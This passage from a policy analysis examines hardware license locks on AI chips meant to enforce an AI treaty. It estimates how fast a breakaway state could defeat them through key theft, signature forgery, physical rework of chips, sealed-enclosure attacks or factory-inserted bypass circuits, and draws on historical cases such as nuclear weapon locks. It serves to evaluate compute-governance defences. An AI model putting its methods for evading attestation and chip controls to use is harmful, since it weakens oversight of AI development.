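Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners can do with its chips. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, so Nvidia gave a new card, the RTX 3060, a limiter that recognized Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. The company said the driver, the chip and the firmware worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

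The card went on sale in late February. About three weeks later, Nvidia acknowledged that one of its test drivers had removed the limit by mistake. Nvidia introduced a revised limiter in May 2021 and extended it to other cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

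The first failure is more instructive for a treaty. Nobody had to break a signature, because the chipmaker had published official software without the restriction, and owners who had it could keep it. Any signed test version that leaked would pose the same danger to a licensing scheme, unless rollback protection covered it. The second failure shows how well a software bypass scales, because NiceHash did the work once and miners around the world could download the result.

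The year that the revised limiter lasted is not a reliable estimate of how long a state would need to circumvent a treaty lock. A treaty lock might last longer. The limiter had to tell mining from gaming, and Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler because it treats all work alike. Nvidia was also only protecting its supply of gaming cards, so it had less reason than a treaty body to spend heavily on security. But a treaty lock might also fail sooner, because the limiter's attackers were miners and small software firms rather than intelligence agencies. They also started work only when the limiter appeared, while a state could finish its work before the breakout, in which case the lock would cause no delay.

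### What the 2026 cryptographic results touch

An attacker who can forge signatures can replace the firmware without a stolen key or a flaw in the code. AI systems made this threat more pressing in the autumn of 2026. Until then, treaty designers could treat it as a distant worry about quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA and the other signature schemes in common use.

RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that produced it. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number, a record at the time, with computing equivalent to running roughly 2,700 processor cores for a year. NIST, the American standards agency, had already disallowed 1,024-bit RSA signatures after 2013.

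The 3,072-bit signatures on Hopper and Blackwell firmware are much harder to forge. The best published method for factoring numbers this large is the number field sieve. By its standard formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number, and breaking a 3,072-bit key takes about 10^18 times as much as factoring that number. Faster factoring would not break ECDSA, which Petrie chose for the licenses of the later security blocks, because it depends on a different mathematical problem.

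The new findings are harder to assess. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but did not name the schemes. They ruled out the new *post-quantum* standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers and which use different mathematics. This makes RSA and ECDSA obvious candidates, but the companies have confirmed neither. Three days earlier, American agencies had said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

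The two companies told the American government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the details, so the United States may understand the limits of current signatures better than other potential treaty members do. If the weaknesses extend to chip firmware, that knowledge could be an advantage, but it might not last, since the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

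The replacements are also open to some doubt. ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published papers around the end of November that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA, and Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new methods are quantum algorithms and do not break lattice-based cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a July attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was using it. A cautious designer could use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hashes, which are functions that scramble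 data, instead of lattices.

Switching to post-quantum cryptography is unusually slow for chips. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, mostly by changing software. But *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for American national security systems, that firmware signatures and the hardware behind them may be impossible to update. Owners may have to replace the devices. Nvidia could probably change some of the later checks in the H100's start-up sequence, but not the one in its boot ROM. Post-quantum licenses would not solve this problem, because an attacker who could forge the firmware signature would remove the license check.

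### Defenses and what they cost

One remedy for the chipmaker's excessive power is to require several signatures on firmware as well as on licenses. The chip would accept an update only if, say, three of five approvers had signed it. This rule would have to be in the boot ROM or other fixed circuitry, because Nvidia could remove a rule in the firmware with an ordinary update, so it could not be securely added to existing chips. It would also slow urgent repairs, since an approver could delay a patch while it studied the flaw, or refuse to sign unless the others made concessions.

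A second defense limits the damage from a stolen key. Petrie suggests different license keys for different batches of chips. If the example state's 100,000 licensed chips came from ten equal batches, one stolen key would release 10,000 of them. With those and its 20,000 unlicensed chips, the state could finish the training run in about 96 days, compared with 24 if a single key covered everything. The approvers would have to guard ten keys instead of one, and storing them all in the same vault would lose most of the benefit. Separate keys also would not protect against a flaw in code that every batch shares.

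The most thorough defense is to build the lock into the chip's wiring instead of its firmware. Petrie's security blocks do this with the license check and the approvers' public keys, so new firmware cannot remove them. Engineers can also examine such a small circuit much more closely than the firmware of a whole chip.

A flaw in the wiring, however, cannot be patched, and the only fix is new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with a newly designed lock would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work on the lock to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Firmware can be patched, which helps most with flaws that the defenders find first. It helps much less in a breakout, because the state would refuse any patch that arrived after it left the treaty, and nobody would have written one for a flaw that the state had kept secret.

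Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip to reduce the risk of a single fatal mistake. Some would use ECDSA, some would use post-quantum signatures, and some would share a secret 256-bit key with the approver. A fourth kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly license would have to reproduce 50 of them. An eavesdropper who saw five years of licenses would know at most half of the bits, and Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of one license would still take about a year at one try per second. The chip needs all of its blocks to compute correctly, so a breakthrough against one scheme would leave the others working.

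The shared secrets are harder to fit into a treaty than public keys, because whoever can check a license with a shared secret can also create one. If every approver kept a full copy, an approver state could license its own chips on the day it left the treaty. The approvers would have to split each secret among themselves or entrust it to a party that none of them controlled. Mixing designs also increases the risk to honest owners, because a fault in any one kind of block could stop their chips.

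## How far would a physical attack on the chips get?

A state without a stolen key or a firmware flaw that unlocks every chip at once would have to attack the hardware. Its engineers could take the servers apart and alter the chips, or the circuit boards around them, until the lock stopped working. They would have to repeat this work on each of the 100,000 licensed chips.

### What one chip costs

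To attack the chips physically, a state has to find a method that works and then carry it out on each chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, whether the state can attack a whole fleet this way depends on how often the attack succeeds, how much equipment the state has, and how much time and money each chip takes. A state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to the work.

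Time would constrain a government more than money. Even if unlocking each chip cost as much as a new H100, about $31,000 in 2025, unlocking all 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion, which a large state could afford. But if each chip occupies a workstation for a full day, finishing within a year would require about 274 workstations, with trained people at each.

O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reworked consumer graphics cards for AI data centers. Those cards had no defenses against rework, so the case shows only that factories can manage the labor and logistics.

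The tools are also improving. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. But chips now have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes it harder to find and reach a particular circuit. Chipmakers use similar equipment to find faults in their own products, so a state with a chip industry would already have some of the machines and staff an attack would need.

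### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's security blocks multiply the work needed to attack each chip. Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one attack to succeed. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse this, since the attacker has to get past all of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so a chip like the H100, with 80 billion, has room for 10,000 blocks.

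The most direct attack is to edit the wiring of each block with an ion beam. Petrie points out that the features on current AI chips are smaller than most of these machines can resolve. The designer can also put the lock's transistors right next to the ones that do the block's useful work, so that a slip breaks the chip. If each edit succeeds independently with probability p, all 10,000 succeed with probability p^10,000:

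- p = 99.9 percent: about one chip in 22,000 survives
- p = 99.99 percent: about 37 percent of chips survive
- p = 99.999 percent: about 90 percent of chips survive

This assumes that the state has to deal with the blocks one by one, and its engineers would look for a way to avoid that. They might write training software that uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie suggests that auditors check the layout to confirm that every path runs through several blocks. The engineers might also try to disrupt all the blocks at once by disturbing the voltage. Petrie suggests countering this by having the blocks run their checks at random moments and having detectors reset the usage allowance when they sense a disturbance.

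A partial success might also be enough. Chipmakers routinely sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, so if each block guarded a single core, the state could free some cores and do without the rest. Petrie expects any broken part to spoil the whole computation, but that would require at least some of the blocks to sit on pathways that the whole chip shares.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist voltage disturbances and to keep their power use from revealing secrets, and Ansari thinks the published design leaves too little room for it. Leaked secrets are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, which stores only a public key. Protection against voltage disturbances would still take space, but 10,000 blocks would fill only 1 percent of an H100 even if each block doubled in size.

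The main opponent in Petrie's paper is a secret project outside government with about $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks its own chips only as a more ambitious case, and does not promise that the blocks would survive a breakout.

### One guard in a sealed enclosure

The main alternative is to protect a single guard very well. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with the second processor that Aarne and Petrie's scheme relies on. This processor would be the guard, and all data and instructions would pass through it. Sensors in the enclosure's walls would detect a break-in, and the enclosure might then permanently disable the chip.

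Companies have sold cryptographic processors in such enclosures for decades. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American security standard for this equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device had failed. Confidence that these enclosures could keep out a government has fallen. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best ones. Eight months later, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concluded that states probably could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

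An enclosure has some advantages over scattered blocks. Designers can concentrate their defenses on one boundary, and suppliers might be able to fit enclosures to existing chips. Other governments can also inspect a small, open-source guard without seeing the chip's proprietary design.

The enclosure has to let heat out through its walls without leaving a way in for tools. A Blackwell B200, the successor to the H100, gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculate that two centimeters of solid copper over a 700-watt chip would leave the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. That might be tolerable, but it would take a lot of copper. Liquid cooling with a heat exchanger in the wall is another option.

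Repairs are also awkward, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 54 stops a day. Most would probably not require opening an enclosure, but some would, and a state could use those repairs as cover for tampering. Designers could include spare chips, or put many chips in one large enclosure that is easier to build and cool. But a large enclosure helps the attacker, because opening it frees every chip inside.

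The guard is also useful only if the chip cannot run without it. One proposal is to encrypt the chip's firmware with a key derived from the physical irregularities of the enclosure, so that a break-in destroys the key. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state that obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all its chips.

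No AI chip in production has either defense. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a demonstration version of the guard was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, including the AI processor, but they did not expect it to be fully secure. A tamper-evident enclosure for data centers might take one to three years to develop. An enclosure that could stop a state from attacking the chips openly is a more distant goal, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

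*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about putting any such mechanism on the AI chip itself. Chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. Without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, the mechanism would probably have flaws that nobody could repair. The paper describes this risk as especially high for complex mechanisms, which is a point in favor of Petrie's simple blocks. It argues for putting the verification on separate hardware, as the enclosed guard partly does.

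In theory, the blocks look stronger than enclosed guards against a breakout. Once the state's engineers could reliably open one enclosure, they could build special tools and train technicians to open the rest the same way. Even a perfected method for defeating the blocks would need thousands of delicate steps on every chip. Ansari favors enclosed guards for international verification, where the main aim is to catch cheating, so the recommendation may not hold for a breakout. Designers could also use both, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible extra protections for the blocks.

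### How many chips a day?

Nobody has published a measured cost of defeating a lock on an AI chip, so the inputs here are assumptions:

- The state runs 500 workstations around the clock.
- It needs 30 days to find a method and set up the workstations.
- One chip in ten breaks.
- All licenses run out on the first day, and each freed chip joins the training run immediately.

The remaining assumption is the time per chip. Reworking a circuit board to defeat a weak lock might take a tenth of a day, and opening a sealed enclosure with one chip inside might take a full day. If each edit to the security blocks takes ten minutes, ten thousand edits on one chip would take 69 days. To lose only one chip in ten, the state could fail on at most one edit in about 95,000.

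| Work on each chip | Chips processed per day | Circumvention time for all 100,000 | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework the circuit board | 5,000 | 50 days | 59 days |
| Open a sealed enclosure | 500 | 230 days | 96 days |
| Edit 10,000 security blocks | 7 | 38 years | 143 days |

The breakout can finish long before the state has freed its last chip. The earlier formula assumed that the locked chips all came back on one day, but a physical attack frees them gradually. The training run needs about 2.9 million chip-days of work. With sealed enclosures, the state has 20,000 unlicensed chips from the start and gains 450 working chips a day after day 30. If T is the breakout time in days:

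- 20,000 × T + ½ × 450 × (T − 30)² = 2.9 million
- T ≈ 96 days

If other states noticed on day 5, they would have 91 days of warning. By day 96 the state would have freed about 30,000 chips, less than a third of its licensed stock. The security blocks would achieve nearly as much as any lock could, because the unlicensed chips alone would finish the run in 145 days.

Doubling the number of workstations to 1,000 would shorten the enclosure attack only from 96 days to 83, since the state would still need its 30 days of preparation and the first freed chips would still arrive a few at a time. Breakage would affect the timing even less. If half the chips broke instead of a tenth, the breakout would take 107 days, 11 days longer, and the state would have ruined about 19,000 chips worth some $600 million.

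The size of the enclosure matters much more. One of Nvidia's current server racks holds 72 chips. If each enclosure surrounded a whole rack and still took a day to open, the state would have only 1,389 enclosures to open. It would finish in three days, and the breakout would take about 52 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions, as an extreme case, treating a whole data center as the secure enclosure, but in a breakout the state would already be inside it.

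These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Freed chips might be unreliable, and technicians would have to put them back into servers and reconnect them before using them in a run. But a state might also find a shortcut after its first few hundred chips that soon cuts the time needed from, say, a day to an hour.

### Broken seals and open violators

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers: commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Against the first two, a lock only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, Ansari's realistic standard is that tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors could find that evidence by examining chips, cutting some open, or comparing the chips in a data center with a registry. But in what O'Gara and colleagues, using categories from CNAS, call an openly adversarial setting, attackers are "indifferent to this being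 discovered".

Petrie and colleagues say tamper evidence is useful only if someone can inspect the chips and the misuse does not have to be stopped at once. A breakout meets neither condition, since the state has expelled the inspectors and the training run may finish within weeks.

Ansari's other claim, that a state cannot economically attack thousands of chips one at a time, matters more in a breakout. The claim is convincing if unlocking each chip takes 10,000 ion-beam edits, but much less convincing if a technician can defeat the lock by reworking a circuit board. Sealed enclosures fall somewhere in between. The state also does not have to unlock every chip to shorten the breakout.

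Tamper evidence can still slow a breakout by making it risky to prepare one. Suppose the state has secretly practiced on 200 of its 100,000 registered chips, and inspectors then examine 1,000 at random. If the damage is visible, they have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200. If the state avoids that risk by not practicing, it has to spend the assumed 30 days on preparation after it leaves the treaty. The enclosure attack would then take 96 days and the circuit-board attack 59, compared with 77 and 34 if the method and workstations were ready on the first day. Deterring the state from practicing therefore adds roughly three weeks of warning.

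A state could avoid inspectors by practicing on smuggled chips or on chips it had reported as broken. Large data centers produce a steady supply of broken chips, so a treaty would need rules for collecting or destroying them.

### Laboratory attacks on secure hardware

Many data-center processors have a secure mode similar to the H100's confidential mode, and verification plans often build on the signed reports that it produces about the software running. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on these modes, and one on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card:

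- WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, needed physical access to a server and defeated a secure mode on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).
- TEE.fail, from October 2025, needed physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, and it extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD processors that could also undermine the signed reports of Nvidia GPUs, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes.
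- GPUThor, a software attack from August 2026, defeated the memory-error protection of an Nvidia RTX A6000 and took control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needed no physical access, only control of the server's management software, and could read protected data or forge signed reports on AMD processors.
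- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed one brief visit, control of the server's software and $159 in parts to forge signed reports on Intel processors and interfere with protected programs on AMD ones.

SecurityWeek reports that after TEE.fail, Intel and AMD both said their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access. A state that openly broke the treaty would have all the access these attacks require. It would also have the time, since Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as taking three minutes if the attacker also controls the operating system.

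The cost would hardly matter to a government. If the example state's 100,000 licensed chips were installed eight to a server, parts for the DDRop attack on all 12,500 servers would cost about $2 million, before labor. But forged reports are useful mainly to a state that is still pretending to comply. None of these attacks removed a license lock, because the products had none. They show that university researchers with small budgets can break hardware on which designers might build a verification scheme or a firmware lock. They are much weaker evidence about a purpose-built lock with thousands of blocks, which nobody has yet had the chance to attack.

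### Tampering at the factory

Ansari considers tampering before the chips leave the factory the more serious threat from states. A state with access to the designers, the chip factory or the packaging plant could add a secret way around the lock to every chip in a production run. It would then have no work to do on individual chips after leaving the treaty, so the circumvention time could be close to zero.

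The alteration could be very small. *HAMLOCK* (2025) studies hidden circuits that work together with a tampered AI model, and finds that they need to compare only a few bits. Such a circuit is easy to insert and hard to notice, although researchers have seen few real cases in AI chips. A circuit that opens a license lock would serve a different purpose, but it could be hidden in the same way.

This option, like a forced firmware update, is mainly open to states that host part of the chip industry. A treaty might even make tampering easier if its members can help design the lock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a state steering the design toward an enclosure that is vulnerable to a particular laser attack, and warns that such sabotage may be very hard to rule out with confidence.

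Petrie's remedy is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. The sample could be small. If one production run of 20,000 chips, a fifth of the example state's licensed stock, had a hidden bypass, a random sample of 20 chips from the whole stock would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one from that run. Inspectors would then have to recognize a few altered transistors among 80 billion. A small security block with a published design would be fairly easy to check, but the bypass could be elsewhere on the chip, where the design is proprietary. If the inspectors missed it, the state would have 40,000 working chips on the first day of its breakout and could finish the training run in about 72 days, half the time its unlicensed chips would need alone.

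If the guard is a separate processor, someone could also divert chips from the supply chain before they received their guards. Designers could pair each chip cryptographically with one particular guard, so that the chip would not run without it. Security blocks avoid this problem because the factory makes them in the same process as the rest of the chip.

A state would have to tamper with the chips years before it used them, and the advantage would be temporary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. To keep a bypass in its newest chips, the state would have to tamper with every generation, giving auditors another chance to find it each time.

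## What happened when states seized equipment that others controlled?

No state has yet seized licensed AI chips, so every estimate so far of how long circumvention would take is an assumption. The closest evidence comes from governments and armies that held other equipment while someone else controlled the codes or spare parts. Warheads, airliners and combine harvesters are poor analogies for AI chips, but these cases show how long outside control can last and what weakens it.

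### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range (tactical) weapons. Ukraine claimed to own these weapons, but it could not launch the missiles. The Russian president and a commander in Moscow held launch authority, and underground cables connected the missile bases directly to Moscow.

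*The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two layers of codes, one that the leadership used to authorize an attack and another that launch crews needed to unlock the weapons. Ukraine could still prevent a launch by crude means, such as parking a truck on a missile silo's roof. President Leonid Kravchuk wanted a more dependable veto, a "blocking button" within the launch system. But the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance advised in April 1992 that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement.

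Published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control range from several months to a year and a half. In *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993), Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, gave the shortest. He thought Ukraine might get around the locks quickly and then need several months to program new targets, if Russia did not interfere. TIME reported that senior Russian officers expected the codes to hold for six months to a year, but those officers had a reason to make Ukraine look dangerous, since Russia wanted the warheads. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites unnamed "Western analysts" for an estimate of 12 to 18 months. None of the three estimates comes with a calculation that others could check.

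SIPRI was more doubtful, because aiming the missiles at new targets probably required satellite measurements of the Earth that Ukraine did not have. Ukraine also could not properly maintain the SS-19, which Russia had built, although Ukrainian companies had made most of its blocking devices. Ukraine had built the SS-24, but its blocking devices were Russian, and the missile could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometers.

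Most of the several months in Blair's estimate would have gone into choosing and programming targets. A state that seizes AI chips has no such task, because it can write its own training software. Only the word "rapidly" in his estimate therefore applies to chips. If "rapidly" meant two weeks, a lock of the same strength would give the example state a breakout time of about 36 days, assuming its licenses ran out on the first day. If the Russian officers were right that the locks would have held for six months, the state's unlicensed chips would finish the run first, on day 145. The estimates for Ukraine cover most of the range between no lock and a perfect one, so they are little help in judging how strong a chip lock would be.

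There is also no good evidence that Ukraine tried to break the locks, though Russian officers cited by TIME said it was doing everything it could to break them. Budjeryn, who worked from archives and interviews, found few Ukrainians who wanted a permanent nuclear deterrent. One of them, a retired general, thought a deterrent would require close cooperation with Russia. Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*) that Ukraine could technically have taken control of the weapons "with some effort". Its leaders mostly wanted security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and recognition that the weapons were theirs to give up.

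Ukraine reached a deal with Russia and the United States in January 1994, about 25 months after the Soviet Union broke up, and the last warheads left in May 1996. In the meantime, other states used threats and money as well as the locks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian officials warned that interference with the command systems would be a direct military threat to Russia. The United States made diplomatic recognition conditional on a promise to disarm, and later helped to pay for the disarmament. A perfect lock on the example state's licensed chips would give other states at most 145 days, about a fifth of the time it took to negotiate with Ukraine, so they would have to agree on their threats and offers beforehand.

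The tactical weapons were more urgent because nobody was sure they had working locks. *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) cites the Russian general then in charge of nuclear storage, who said Russia's forces did not have a full set of coded locks until 1993. Russia removed the tactical weapons from Ukraine by May 1992, four years before the last of the long-range warheads. When Ukraine briefly suspended the transfers, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed in place. Parties to a chip treaty could likewise collect unlicensed chips before relying on locks for the rest.

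Outsiders were also slow to learn who was guarding the stored warheads. Pifer and colleagues report that the US State Department at first believed that Russia controlled the storage sites. In autumn 1993, Ukrainian officials said their own personnel ran them, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to one of the American negotiators. Budjeryn gives a different account, and the forum does not resolve the disagreement. If foreign governments could be wrong for almost two years about who was guarding nuclear warheads, treaty drafters should not assume that they would know who controls each data center during a political crisis.

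### A lock meant for allies

The United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons because it was stationing them in other countries. In June 1962, President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which committed the government to buying such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that Kennedy had halted further deliveries to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks. Officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

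The lock is called a *permissive action link*, or PAL. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) lists terrorists, enemy states and rogue American troops among the people it should stop, but says the original motivation was concern about allies. Bellovin also quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end", meaning that an attacker should have to work through the rest of the weapon to reach the lock. Petrie's security blocks are similar in that their transistors sit among the ones that do the chip's useful work.

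The early PALs used a four-digit code, with only 10,000 possible values. If nothing limited wrong guesses, someone trying one code every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. A lock like that could still be useful if American forces were close enough to retake the weapon within a day. The designers of a chip lock cannot count on anyone retaking the chips, because they would be deep inside the territory of a state that might have nuclear weapons.

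No ally is known to have seized one of these weapons, so the locks have had no public test in more than sixty years. An ally that tried would also have risked losing American protection, and that risk may have deterred allies more than the locks did.

A warhead lock has to be more reliable than a chip lock. It must hold on every weapon because a single working bomb would be a disaster, whereas a chip treaty can tolerate a few hundred unlocked chips. An ally could also take a locked warhead apart and try to build a new bomb from its uranium or plutonium, while dismantling a locked AI chip yields nothing that could train a model.

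But the United States has advantages that a treaty body would lack. It designs the weapons, keeps the details secret and holds the codes. Rival states would insist on inspecting a chip lock, and each might want a share of the keys. A chip treaty also has to restrain the states that help run it, whereas PALs don't restrain the American government, which can unlock its own weapons whenever it likes.

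### Russia's leased airliners

Russia's airlines leased about 80 percent of their planes when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. More than 500 of the planes belonged to Western leasing companies, an analyst told Michigan Public (2022). Sanctions required the owners to end the leases by March 28 and take the planes back. The Russian government responded by banning the export of foreign-owned leased aircraft (Kennan Institute) and putting hundreds of them on its own register (Reuters). Five charter airlines had kept jets at foreign airports, apparently so the owners could collect them. The owners recovered 75 planes in all, according to Derber's *Russian Airlines Shrug Off Parts Sanctions*.

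The planes had no lock, so their owners could not ground them remotely. The owners could repossess a plane if it landed in a country willing to help, and manufacturers could withhold parts, software updates and technical support. Many people expected these measures to be enough. DW's *Russia's commercial airlines face a slow death*, from November 2022, quotes a Russian aviation expert who said that stealing spare parts had become a matter of survival for the industry.

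Russia's commercial fleet shrank modestly. Espreso, relaying figures that Bloomberg took from the aviation data company Cirium, reported that the number of Airbus and Boeing jets Russian carriers were flying fell 14 percent after a year of war, from 544 to 467. The consultants Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni, in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*, put the decline in the whole commercial fleet at 17 percent in 2022 and expected it to take ten years to recover. But Derber reported that after about 18 months of sanctions the fleet was almost back to its pre-war size, apart from the 75 planes the owners had recovered, and that the airlines had imported at least $1.2 billion worth of parts since May 2022.

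Many of the parts came through middlemen. Reuters' *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* traces one American-made navigation device that reached a Russian airline by way of the United Arab Emirates. A civil engineering firm in Tajikistan shipped it. Airlines also took parts from one plane to repair another, as Russia's aviation regulator acknowledged in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes.

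Cutting off supplies would do even less against an AI breakout, because a training run takes only weeks. If the example state lost 14 percent of its chips on the first day, rather than over a year, an unlocked run would take 28 days instead of 24. Ordinary breakdowns would disable fewer chips than that. If it stopped at the same rate as Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 120,000 chips would stop about 1,550 times in 24 days. Even if every stop ruined a chip, the state would lose only 1.3 percent of its chips.

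However, the comparison with Russia's airlines makes AI clusters look sturdier than they are. When one plane is grounded, the others can still fly, but one missing network switch can idle hundreds of chips until someone replaces it. A state planning a breakout would presumably stockpile such parts in advance, whereas the airlines had to find theirs after the sanctions began.

### The harvesters from Melitopol

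In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a farm machinery dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines' GPS made it possible to track them to a particular village. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found them locked remotely.

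CNN's account of the lock comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but DW found some support for it. Vaderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen machinery, commented online that the machines had been remotely locked.

It is unclear how long the lock held. The contact believed the thieves had already found consultants in Russia to help bypass it, and DW reported that some experts thought this was possible. Some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions. Those restrictions differ from an anti-theft lock, but the pirated software, like the tools that defeated Nvidia's mining limiter, shows that owners can share a bypass once someone has written it. Even if the lock held, the thieves could sell the harvesters for parts.

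This is the only one of the four cases in which someone disabled seized equipment remotely, but it is the weakest guide to what would happen in a breakout. The troops were looters who apparently did not know about the lock until the machines failed to start. A government breaking a treaty would know about the lock in advance and could block a shutdown signal. Petrie's expiring licenses don't depend on a signal, but nobody has tried them on stolen equipment.

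### How chips differ

| Equipment | Units held | What outsiders could withhold | Time pressure on the new holder | Value of a few working units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's long-range weapons | About 1,800 warheads | Codes, targeting data, maintenance | Moderate, as the weapons aged | High |
| US weapons in allied countries | None known to be seized | Codes | High, with American forces nearby | Very high |
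| Russia's leased airliners | More than 400 | Parts, updates, technical support | Low | Moderate, since each plane can fly alone |
| Melitopol farm machinery | 27 | Permission to start | Low | Moderate, since each machine works alone |
| The example state's licensed chips | 100,000 | Licenses | High, if others might attack | Very low |

If Ukraine had unlocked all of its roughly 1,800 long-range warheads, it would have been one of the world's largest nuclear powers. By contrast, if the example state unlocked 1,800 chips on the first day, its breakout time would fall only from 145 days to 133. A training run needs so many chips working together that a chip lock can fail on many of them and still preserve most of the delay, unless a software bypass unlocks every chip at once.

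Expertise mattered more than possession of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but it would probably matter less for chips. Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain and target the weapons, and would have had to build part of a nuclear industry to replace that help. A country able to attempt a frontier training run already has engineers who can operate a large cluster. It may need outside help only to unlock the chips, so the lock would have to provide nearly all of the delay.

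Time pressure could work for or against a chip lock. Russia's airlines had years to find new suppliers and faced little risk of attack while they looked. A state that breaks an AI treaty might face sabotage or an air strike within weeks, so even a short delay could decide the outcome. But it can also prepare before it leaves the treaty. Ukraine and the looters in Melitopol had little chance to do so, since Ukraine inherited its arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed and the looters apparently discovered the lock only after driving the harvesters to Chechnya. A state that had spent two years studying its own chips would probably get past the lock much faster than either could.

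The greatest difference between these cases and an AI treaty is who holds the keys. None of the cases tests a lock under shared control. Ukraine had no launch codes, and the United States withholds the codes to its locks from allies. Under an AI treaty, the state that seizes the chips may be one of the approvers, with its own key and allies who might lend it theirs.

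## How much could the state do with chips that have no lock?

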